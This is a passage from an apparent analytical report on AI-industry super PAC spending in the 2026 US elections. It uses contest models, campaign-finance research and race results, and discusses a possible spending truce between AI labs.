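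As the lower half of the table shows, a side's best response rises until its rival spends a quarter of *V*, and then it falls. At the turning point, both sides spend the same amount and have an even chance of winning. A side that is more likely to win should therefore answer extra spending with more of its own, while a side that is more likely to lose should cut back. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, traces this result to the economist Avinash Dixit and shows that it holds in a wide family of contests where luck plays a part. It can fail when the two sides differ in how they turn effort into results, as the AI networks may well do. If Brad Carson of Public First is right that the public already agrees with him, his dollars buy more than his opponents' do, and the network with the smaller budget could be the favourite.

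### Unequal sides

Contests between unequal sides are less symmetrical than the phrase "arms race" suggests. The table shows how much each side spends at the point where neither would want to change its budget.

| Stronger side's value | Weaker side's value | Stronger side spends | Weaker side spends | Stronger side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $50 million | $32 million | $8 million | 80% |
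| $200 million | $100 million | $44.4 million | $22.2 million | 67% |
| $400 million | $50 million | $39.5 million | $4.9 million | 89% |

One side's decision to raise its budget can provoke or deter its rival, depending on which side does it. When the weaker side comes to care more about winning, both sides spend more. The stronger side spends an extra $12.4 million, but its chance of winning still drops from 80% to 67%. When the stronger side comes to care more, its opponent spends less. Nti's *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* finds the same pattern under more general assumptions.

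*Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) finds that when one side can commit its money first, a favourite commits more than it otherwise would and an underdog commits less. Suppose winning is worth $200 million to the favourite and $50 million to its opponent. A favourite that visibly commits $50 million drives the opponent out, because any sum the opponent then spent would exceed its expected gain. But if the opponent values winning at $100 million, it will respond to the same $50 million by spending about $21 million. A large announced budget therefore deters only opponents who care a little about the issue. In the first example, an underdog that moves first does best by spending about $3 million instead of $8 million, which leads the favourite to spend $22 million instead of $32 million.

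People only partly behave this way. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports an experiment in which favourites who moved first did overcommit and underdogs often chose the best reply. Together, the two sides wasted more of the prize than they would have if neither had moved first.

### Money that nobody spends

Alex Bores told NOTUS that $100 million was in some sense just a venture capital investment for Leading the Future's donors, since their returns could be trillions. If he meant that literally, the contest model predicts far more spending than occurred. Under the model, two sides that each valued winning at $1 trillion should spend $250 billion apiece. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races in the whole cycle. The donors may have doubted that elections would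 bring anything like those returns, or they may have expected influence from money they never spent.

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) developed the second idea. In its model, an interest group can make its gift to one candidate depend on what the opponent promises. Suppose the group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and tells her that her opponent will get $10,000 if she refuses to help. By agreeing, she gains $2,000 and keeps $10,000 from her opponent, so the group gets the support that $12,000 would have bought without the threat. The weaker candidate gives support worth $8,000 and receives nothing.

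Their real example is the American sugar industry. It gave $2.8 million in the 1998 election cycle, while federal protection was worth about $1 billion a year to it. Eleven sugar PACs each held at least $10,000 in reserve, the most that one PAC could give a candidate per cycle, so together they could have given $110,000 to any House winner's opponent. Across all 435 seats, those possible donations add up to $48 million, forty times what the sugar PACs actually gave to House candidates.

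Chamon and Kaplan tested the model on House elections from 1984 to 1990. PACs that gave to both parties almost never gave to both candidates in the same race, although standard models predict they would in close contests. These PACs also gave more to candidates who won easily than to those in close races, which makes sense for a donor who wants a favour from whoever holds the seat. This evidence is indirect because other motives could produce the same pattern, and Chamon and Kaplan concede that explicit threats are hard to document.

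The candidates in the paper faced a cap on gifts, but super PACs have no cap, so threats can now be far larger. The model also includes only one interest group. A second group that promises to defend anyone the first attacks could cancel much of the threat. Carson made such a promise in June, when he said that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". A threat or promise costs nothing if everyone believes it, but a group may first have to spend money to show that it will follow through.

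### Caps can make it worse

Limiting what each side may spend can increase total spending, as Che and Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998). In their model, the side that spends more wins, and the loser doesn't get its money back. Suppose winning is worth $200 million to one side and $50 million to the other. Without a cap, they spend a combined $31.25 million on average, and the side with more at stake wins 87.5% of the time. The other side holds back because it expects to be outspent.

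Now suppose neither side may spend more than $20 million. The weaker side can match its rival by spending the maximum, which gives it an even chance at a prize it values at $50 million. Both sides spend $20 million, so the total rises to $40 million. In this example, any cap between about $15.6 million and $25 million increases total spending. A cap of $10 million reduces the total to $20 million.

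The result depends on a strict cap. In a 2006 reply to critics, Che and Gale describe an objection from Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein, who showed that a cap has no effect if lobbyists can exceed it by paying gradually more. Donors can get around American limits on gifts to candidates in roughly this way, by turning to a super PAC once they reach the limit. In *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation*, however, Drazen, Limão and Stratmann present data from US states that fit their own prediction that moderate caps lead more lobbies to form and can raise total contributions. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a tighter cap can also increase the money that changes hands, because an interest group has to pay for what it used to get by threats, but the group's influence always falls.

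### The New York 12th District

The two networks fought directly over one seat in 2026, in the Democratic primary for a safe district in Manhattan. In November 2025, before the governor had signed Bores's RAISE Act, Leading the Future announced that it would target him (Janssen, 2026, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, thought the network wanted to show every member of Congress that regulating AI meant "complete political destruction".

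By 19 February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on advertisements and messages against Bores. That day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported the first spending in response, $450,000 from Public First's Democratic super PAC. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that four months later, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million and groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million. Micah Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

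Published totals for the race differ, mostly because they count different groups.

| Count | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Stan, Public First network only | $8.1 million | About $15 million |
| Rogelberg, all pro-safety super PACs | $8 million | $19 million |
| Leading the Future's own statement, five super PACs | – | $21 million |

Estimates of the spending against him agree closely, and an October count put it at $8.2 million. The wider figure for the other side includes super PACs outside the Public First network. Sledge's combined total of $21.3 million leaves about $13 million for Public First, which is less than Stan's figure, though different cut-off dates might explain the gap. The $27 million in the headline of *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) is the sum of her two figures. Leading the Future's estimate of $21 million for its opponents'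 spending is the least reliable number because the network had an interest in making them look extravagant.

The race met the first condition for an arms race, since each side's total grew many times over after the other entered. It nearly met the second. Bores's backers saw him lose, but Leading the Future did not get a friendlier congressman, because Lasher had promised much the same AI policy. Both networks might have done as well by spending nothing. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was the expected winner anyway and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The result is also a reason for caution about the contest model, which would have made Bores the favourite because his side had about two-thirds of the AI money. The model describes a two-sided contest in which money decides the odds, but this primary had several candidates and other large donors.

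Leading the Future had attacked Bores for months before anyone paid to defend him, so its claim that its opponents started the spending doesn't fit the dates. Its case is stronger if the fight began with legislation. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the network probably would not exist if Anthropic had not pushed for state AI laws. He may be right, and if so, a lab that keeps its money out of elections to avoid a fight could still provoke election spending by lobbying for a bill.

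### Who raised what, and when

Leading the Future raised over $50 million between August and December 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). It raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. In April, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Common Dreams later put the total at $125 million, but the main super PAC's filings show $75.8 million by the end of June. The larger totals cover affiliated groups and may include pledges, such as the Brockmans' second $25 million, which never arrived.

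The amounts in the filings for 2025 and early 2026 already add up to more than $75 million, so the main super PAC raised less than $1 million from April to June. It reported no new donations from July to September (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

Public First's fundraising, by contrast, surged. In February, Carson said the network had raised nearly the $50 million it had pledged to spend on the midterms. Around the time of the New York primary, it announced a total of more than $80 million, including $20 million from the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had not added to its first gift by then, so the surge came from other donors. Anthropic's second $20 million, in July, would bring the total above $100 million.

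These totals are hard to compare. Public First's total comes from its own announcement, covers a non-profit, and includes Anthropic's restricted gifts. According to the filings in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, its three super PACs held only about $2.1 million at the end of June, whereas Leading the Future's main committee held $31.5 million after passing $20 million to its affiliates. Public First had spent its super PACs' money almost as fast as it came in, but Leading the Future kept a reserve, which is consistent with a strategy of relying on threats.

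Public First's organisers credited their June surge to a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks on candidates. The timing supports that explanation, though fundraisers have good reason to offer it. The attack on Bores seems to have made safety-minded donors value winning more. In the contest model, a favourite that raises its opponents' stakes in this way has to spend more and is still less likely to win.

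### Why Leading the Future faded

By October, Leading the Future, the network that had expected to dominate the midterms, was spending cautiously. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, according to his analysis as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Its final total for those races was about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. It still had over $20 million in cash in mid-October according to Hashim and Irwin, or $34 million according to Bot Mutiny. It may have held back because its opponents deterred it, because the public turned against it, or because its donors regretted giving.

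Donors' regret helps explain the missing donations, but not why the network avoided close races when it had at least $20 million in the bank. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans gave the main super PAC $75 million, all but about $800,000 of what it had raised by June, so its fundraising depended on four people. The Brockmans gave no more after OpenAI's staff objected to their role, and nobody replaced them. The investor Ron Conway also regretted his gift, according to his adviser Jay Carney, but he could have given the main super PAC at most about $800,000 by June.

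Deterrence would explain Leading the Future's caution if it stayed out of races because Public First was ready to fight it there. After the New York primary, it may have expected heavy spending in response, and Kovacevich thought another such battle was unlikely. The other safety groups were also growing. Hashim and Irwin list $1.2 million that Guardrails Alliance had spent against Leading the Future's candidates and $4 million in spending announced by a new group, Tomorrow Together. But Leading the Future's donations had dried up in the spring, before most of this money appeared. The safety groups also kept increasing their budgets in October while Leading the Future was retreating, so they can't have been reacting only to its spending.

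Public opinion is a better explanation for what happened in the autumn. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI they never asked for. Hashim thinks a series of incidents with rogue AI systems made the network's policy positions untenable. But in the spring, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, according to the polling firm Blue Rose, so public pressure was probably weaker when donations first stopped.

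Spending on safe seats doesn't settle the matter, because Chamon and Kaplan would expect it from any group that wants favours from likely winners. Leading the Future's support for Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, is more telling. A network that could frighten legislators would expect them to move towards its position, but this one spent $200,000 supporting a legislator who had moved away. Lasher, too, called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies after watching what the network had done to his opponent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes a similar point about the cryptocurrency super PACs, whose leverage rested largely on legislators' fear and shrank when the PACs lost.

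The evidence from 2026 that spending provokes rivals is better than the evidence that it deters them. Leading the Future's launch prompted the creation of a rival network, and its first big attack helped that rival raise money. Leading the Future declined more because of a few donors and an unfriendly public than because of its opponents' spending.

### The People's Pledge

If spending mostly provokes more spending, both sides could gain by agreeing to stop. Conditional restraint is a promise not to spend on elections as long as named rivals also refrain. The best-known American example comes from the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race between Republican incumbent Scott Brown and Democratic challenger Elizabeth Warren.

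Outside groups had begun to advertise on both sides in 2011, and the candidates had no legal power to stop them. In January 2012 the candidates signed an agreement called the People's Pledge. If an outside group ran a television, radio or online ad that supported one candidate or attacked the other, the candidate it helped would give half the ad's cost to a charity of the opponent's choice.

Under the penalty, Brown's campaign would lose $500,000 if a group spent $1 million supporting him. Because federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest advertising rates, that $500,000 might have bought nearly as much airtime as the group's $1 million. A group that wanted Brown to win therefore had little reason to advertise for him. His campaign did make two penalty payments, totaling about $35,000, after a small political committee and the American Petroleum Institute ran advertisements that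 helped him.

Common Cause, which favours such pledges, later calculated that outside groups accounted for 9% of spending in the race, compared with between 47% and 64% in three other competitive Senate races that year. The difference is large, but three races are a small sample. The election was still expensive. The candidates spent more than $70 million, and outside groups continued to pay for mail and canvassing, which the pledge didn't cover. But the pledge changed who paid for the advertisements, and voters could at least hold candidates responsible for their own.

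Brown lost, and when he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire two years later, he turned down his opponent's offer of the same terms. This kind of pledge lasts only while both sides expect to benefit from it.

### What a pact between labs would need

A pact that bound only Anthropic and OpenAI as companies would have changed almost nothing in 2026, because the important money came from executives and investors. A useful pact would have to cover them.

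Executives such as Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei could sign in their own names. Investors are harder to bind, because Andreessen Horowitz has interests in AI law that go well beyond its stake in OpenAI, and Larsen doesn't need Anthropic's permission to support a candidate. The People's Pledge may offer a solution, since Brown and Warren also made promises about people they didn't control. When its executives or named large investors gave to election groups, a lab could agree to pay half that amount to a charity chosen by the other lab. Under those terms, OpenAI would have owed $37.5 million for the $75 million that four people gave to Leading the Future. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to be penalized for Andreessen's donations. An investor with stakes in both labs, or a grudge against one, could also donate just to trigger the penalty.

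The pact would also need to cover gifts to non-profits that pay for election work or pass money to super PACs, or donors would give through those groups instead. Outsiders can see some breaches quickly, because super PACs must report large independent spending within 48 hours, and within 24 hours close to an election. Donors' names become public later, if at all. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog considers a breach of disclosure rules. The labs would therefore have to open some of their records to an auditor they both accept.

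A fine alone might not be enough to keep both sides to the agreement. If the two equal sides that value winning at $100 million both abstain, each has an expected gain of $50 million per election. A side that secretly breaks the agreement can raise its gain to nearly $100 million for one election by spending a small sum. If the other side then resumes spending permanently, each gains only $25 million in every later election. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if a side values a gain at the next election at least two-thirds as much as the same gain now. A lab that expects AI to transform the world within a few years may value later elections less than that. Fast disclosure would help by letting the other side respond within days instead of two years later.

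A truce is also harder to reach when the sides are unequal. If winning is worth $200 million to one side and $50 million to the other, the stronger side expects to gain $128 million from the contest but only $100 million from a truce in which neither spends and the odds are even, so it will refuse. If winning becomes worth $100 million to the weaker side, the stronger side's expected gain from the contest falls to $89 million, and it prefers the truce. In general, the favourite prefers a truce when it expects to win the contest less than about 71% of the time. Leading the Future had little reason to accept one in August 2025, when it had no organised opponent. After the midterms, Public First may be the side that thinks it can do better by continuing to spend.

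The law would probably allow a narrow pact among labs to stay out of politics. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, but the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that this ban doesn't cover their joint campaigns to influence legislation. That precedent doesn't settle the question, because the labs would be agreeing not to campaign, but their pact would fix no prices and limit no one's products. The legal risk would grow if the labs used their meetings to discuss release dates, or refused to do business with a lab that broke the pact. Each lab could reduce the risk by publishing its own conditional promise instead of negotiating a joint text, though regulators can treat an invitation and a matching reply as an agreement.

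The pact could not cover staff donations. California, where both labs have their headquarters, forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so neither company could order its engineers to stop giving to candidates. Senior executives could still promise to hold back.

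## Does the money change who wins or what becomes law?

A lab that turns down a truce presumably believes that election money has some effect. Most obviously, it can win votes. It can also influence politicians who hope for it or fear it, draw attention to an issue, and change how people regard the donor. These effects don't always occur together. A super PAC could frighten Congress without changing how anyone votes at the polls, or it could win a seat and make an enemy of the party that takes control.

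### Persuading voters

In a field experiment on campaigning, a campaign contacts some randomly chosen voters and leaves others alone, and researchers compare how the two groups vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies, most of them experiments, with nine of their own, in which canvassers from the group Working America talked to voters at their doors. The earlier studies gave these averages:

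| Contest and timing | Effect on vote share, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

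Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaign contact late in a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and they think the evidence allows for one in 175 at most. In a House race with 300,000 voters, a campaign that reached everybody would win over about 375 people at the lower rate and 1,700 at the higher one. If all of them would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the margin would move by a quarter of a percentage point or by just over one point. The average effect in their nine new studies was zero.

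Their explanation is that voters in a general election can see each candidate's party and have heard most of the arguments by the autumn. Primaries and ballot measures offer no party label, so campaigns have more room to persuade. The evidence is good for ballot measures but thinner for primaries, where a few small studies found very large effects and the confidence interval for the average effect includes zero. Kalla and Broockman also found that general election campaigns sometimes succeed when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the other side spends heavily to identify voters who would object to it.

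Most of these studies tested letters, phone calls and visits, and only two tested television close to a general election. Because super PACs rely heavily on advertising, *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) is a better guide to what super PACs get for their money. It covers more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018, including 3,859 for the House and 331 for the Senate. For each county, it measures how many more ads ran for one side than for the other in the last 64 days of the campaign, including ads from outside groups.

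Campaigns may advertise most where they already expect to do well, so a simple comparison of advertising and votes would be misleading. Sides and colleagues therefore compared changes in advertising with changes in the vote over time, and compared neighbouring counties on either side of a television market's border. Campaigns buy advertisements for a whole market, so residents of two similar counties a few miles apart can see quite different amounts of advertising.

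Each airing of a television ad had two to four times as much effect in races for the House, the Senate and governor as in presidential races. The ads worked mainly by changing people's minds, since they had no consistent effect on how many Democrats turned out relative to Republicans. Sides and colleagues conclude that a burst of television advertising could swing a fair number of close races below the presidential level.

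The two sets of findings can be reconciled. An effect too small to detect in one experiment can show up across thousands of races, and it can decide a nearly tied race. But to change a result, a spender needs a close race and many more advertisements than the other side, and it can't be sure of either. A lab that wanted the most votes for its money would choose ballot measures, primaries and close contests between little-known candidates.

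### Why win rates mislead

Political groups prefer to advertise a simpler statistic, the share of their candidates who won. Fairshake is the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself. After the November 2026 election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that its network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White, who tracks both industries' spending, sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's side won 74 of 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive races.

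A group can get a high win rate without changing any result. Suppose it backs 80 candidates who each have a 97.5% chance of winning and 20 who have an even chance. It should expect 88 winners even if it buys no advertisements. Ten wins out of 18 could also easily happen by chance, since 18 tosses of a fair coin give at least ten heads about 41% of the time. The comparison is rough because some of Fairshake's candidates in those races were underdogs, but the record is little evidence that Fairshake can pick or make winners.

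Spending small sums on safe candidates keeps a group's win rate high. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted 26 seats where crypto super PACs had spent nearly the same amount, about $150,000 per seat. In 2024, the advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates, 27 of whom had at least a 90% chance of winning (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). A group may have a good reason to help a candidate who is sure to win, such as thanking an ally, but the candidate's victory is not evidence that the help mattered.

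White prefers to count dollars, and by that measure about half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent backed losing candidates. But counting dollars has the opposite bias, because donors put most of their money into the hardest races, where much of it will back losing candidates even if it helps them. Neither count shows how each candidate would have done without the money, which is what matters.

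Ohio shows how hard it is to separate the effect of money from that of the political climate. Crypto groups spent about $133 million on the 2024 elections, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*, including $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown. Fairshake announced that he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". But Brown lost by less than four points while Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11, so he ran well ahead of his party's presidential candidate. Two years later, Brown ran in a special election for Ohio's other seat and won, although the industry spent $64 million against him by White's count. Fairshake had built its reputation in a Republican state in a Republican year, and Brown's win in a Democratic year badly damaged it. The money may still have reduced his vote in both races.

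Crypto's best results in 2026 came in primaries. Of the $48.5 million that its super PACs spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners. That fits the theory that voters are easier to persuade when they can't choose by party, but it could also mean that the PACs are good at choosing strong candidates. Illinois was the main exception. The industry spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary and $2.5 million against a House candidate, La Shawn Ford, and both won. White calculated in *The President's Council of Podcasters* that those two races accounted for 90% of the crypto PACs' spending in the state.

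### The AI networks in November

The AI networks also had high win rates in the primaries. CNBC reported that of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one, Alex Bores's in New York. Yet in late June Fortune looked at 35 elections and concluded that AI companies were "getting very little in return". Both could be true, because most of the winners would probably have won without the money.

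AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to Stan. The table shows how they did in competitive general election races that had a result by the next morning. The figures are White's, except for South Carolina, where Stan reports $4.8 million and White nearly $4.1 million. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks.

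| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) from Leading the Future's super PACs | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) from the Public First network, in his primary | Lost in November |
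| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) from Leading the Future, in her primary; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) from the Public First network | Evans lost |
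| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) from the Public First network, in his primary | Won |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican), including an Alliance for a Better Future advertisement | Lost |

The Democrat won every race in the table that had a Democratic candidate, so party alone would have predicted those results. In Nebraska, Ricketts faced an independent. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Democratic wave explains both its win in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel beat Evans, and its loss in Alabama, where it backed the Republican.

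*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats took both chambers, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. A swing that large outweighs any effect a few million dollars of advertising could plausibly have. Graham's defeat, the AI industry's most expensive in a competitive general election race, therefore doesn't prove that the $4.8 million was useless. She might have lost by more without it, or by less if her opponent, Annie Andrews, had not been able to call her "Data Center Darline". To find out, researchers would need to compare her with similar Republicans whom no AI group supported, but she would differ from them in too many other ways for the answer to be firm.

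The same caution applies to groups on the winning side. Tomorrow Together backs candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, and its candidates won all six races it spent in. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls this a striking example of success for supporters of regulation. But we would equally expect this result from a new group that picked likely winners in October.

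### Moving politicians

Even if election money has little effect on votes, politicians might change their positions because they believe it has more. Gordon Tullock, who devised the contest model, also asked why interest groups spend so little when government decisions are worth so much to them. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder took up his question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Federal campaigns in 2000 cost about $3 billion, while the federal government spent almost $1.8 trillion a year. If donations reliably bought policy, companies would be passing up enormous returns by not giving more.

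Ansolabehere and his colleagues inferred that donations mostly don't buy policy. They collected nearly 40 studies of whether PAC donations predicted how members of Congress voted. In about three-quarters of the tests, the donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donors' interests. Legislators' party, their own beliefs and their constituents' wishes explained far more of how they voted.

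These studies are strong evidence against the view that a $5,000 contribution buys a senator's vote, but weaker evidence about Leading the Future. They examined capped contributions made before super PACs existed, and they looked at recorded votes, so they would miss a bill that never reached the floor because its sponsor backed down. They would also miss the effect of threats to spend that are never carried out, as in Chamon and Kaplan's model. Campaign Legal Center argues that a super PAC's money can determine whether a new member supports a proposal that the donors oppose. That may be true in some cases, but a member who votes as her donors hoped may have agreed with them from the start.

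Crypto again offers the longest record. After 2024 its leaders thought fear was working, and Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". In July 2025 Congress did pass a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Industry money may have helped, but so did a president who had promised to support crypto. The industry's larger aim was a sweeping deregulatory bill. By the middle of 2026, White wrote, it had spent $200 million since 2024 to elect a Congress that would pass one, but the bill was stuck in a dispute over ethics rules for the president, who has crypto interests of his own. Even a legislator willing to help the industry had other concerns. Senator Angela Alsobrooks, one of two Democrats who had voted to advance the bill in committee, called the Republicans' proposed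 compromise "an unserious offer".

AI donors had copied crypto's model while it still looked like a success, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported in February. By November, crypto lobbyists who tried to repair relations with Democrats had met "a wall of resentment", according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026), and people in the industry had begun to argue about whether its campaign had been too aggressive. For a lab that hopes officials of both parties will listen to its warnings, such resentment could do more harm than a lost race.

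### Making AI an issue

In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) suggested that industry-backed groups had made AI "a more visible issue for voters" by raising hundreds of millions of dollars to influence the debate, an effect the donors to Leading the Future can't have wanted. The effect is plausible because a network that spends millions against a state legislator over one bill gives reporters a reason to write about the bill.

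Pollsters disagree about how much AI mattered to voters, largely because they asked different questions.

| Poll | What it asked | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding one's vote, in the voter's own words | Less than 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove one's vote | 1% |
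| Poll reported by the BBC | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

The first two results come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the third from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), and the last from Hiscott and Hendrycks. The first three polls let voters name only one top issue. In the last, voters could call any number of things a major factor, and more of them cited the cost of living and corruption than AI. The results are consistent with many people caring about AI and very few voting on it. Brad Carson of Public First argues that those few still matter, because politics is about "stitching together intense voters", as gun and abortion campaigners have done. The network he runs depends on this being true, but a small bloc can decide a close race.

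Campaigns evidently thought the subject was worth spending money on. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to a Semafor article quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). A Trump-backed super PAC also attacked Democrats over their links to data centres.

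The AI networks probably deserve little of the credit or blame for this. Data centres gave people a local grievance about electricity, water and land that would have existed without any super PAC. In August, *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) attributed the new scepticism about AI in both parties to data centres. Brookings, a Washington think tank, placed them within a wider "techlash" against billionaires, inequality and low taxes on technology firms. Election spending and anger about data centres grew over the same months, so timing can't separate their effects, but the content of the advertisements suggests that data centres mattered more. Democrats' central campaign committee accused Republicans of giving data centre developers $80 billion in tax breaks. Rules for testing frontier models seldom came up, although one advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety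 researcher, warning of human extinction. Even if Anthropic's gifts helped to make AI more prominent, most of the resulting argument wasn't about the issues the company wanted to discuss.

### Did voters punish the spenders?

In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* makes the stronger claim that the money hurt the people who spent it. A candidate's defeat alone doesn't show that the money backfired at the polls, because she might have done no better without it.

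The clearest sign of public anger was that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the webinar Mills reported on that Democratic and Republican areas had voted in much the same way. The Democratic wave therefore can't account for the results. But these voters were deciding whether to have a data centre nearby, and they might have voted the same way if no AI executive had ever given to a super PAC.

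*Voters Lead a Backlash Against the Oligarchy* (Baratta and Wimbish, 2026) describes ballot initiatives in several states that aim to get corporate and undisclosed money out of politics. Americans disliked such money long before AI companies began spending on elections, so support for these measures doesn't show how much the AI networks added to that dislike.

The best evidence on whether voters punish particular candidates for being backed by this money comes from California, and it is mixed. Super PACs funded by technology companies mostly won, chiefly by supporting Democrats in safe districts, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). In some of the races they lost, the money had become a main subject of the campaign. A backlash is plausible there, but candidates are most likely to attack an opponent's donors when they have other advantages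 too, which could also explain the losses. A proper test would be to tell randomly chosen voters who had paid for a candidate's advertisements and see whether support fell. Polls in which voters call AI money toxic come close to this, but they prompt people to think about donors, when most voters in November were thinking about prices.

### What can be traced into law

To show that a donation changed a law, one must show that it changed who held a seat or what that person did, and that the seat affected the result. Each step makes an effect much less likely. Suppose $5 million raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, and her vote has a 2% chance of deciding an important bill. The chance that the money changes the law through her vote is then 0.1%. The chance is higher for a specialist such as Bores, whose influence would have gone beyond one vote.

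The 2026 donations can't have caused the defeat of the ten-year moratorium or the passage of the safety laws in California and New York, because all three happened in 2025.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought the Democratic victory in November had made strong AI legislation much more likely. He thought AI had not decided people's votes, outside certain local races and ballot measures. On the morning after the election, he expected Democrats to win as many as 261 House seats, with 218 needed for a majority. Even if Public First's $600,000 was the whole reason Rutinel beat Evans, Democrats would have controlled the House without him.

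Donors can make a more modest claim about individual members. Rutinel will vote on AI bills in a seat that Evans would otherwise have held, and safety-minded donors supported him in the primary and the general election. If Congress votes on preemption, researchers could compare the votes of members whom Leading the Future helped to those of members it ignored from the same party and similar districts. They would have to account for members' positions before the spending, because the network mostly chose people who already agreed with it.

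## What companies with climate pledges did through their trade groups

Companies that pledged to help limit climate change have a much longer record in national politics than AI labs, which have taken part for only a few years. Many of these companies supported climate action in their own name while their dues to trade associations paid for lobbying against it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also joined trade associations, some of which have opposed AI safety laws.

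### How dues turn into opposition

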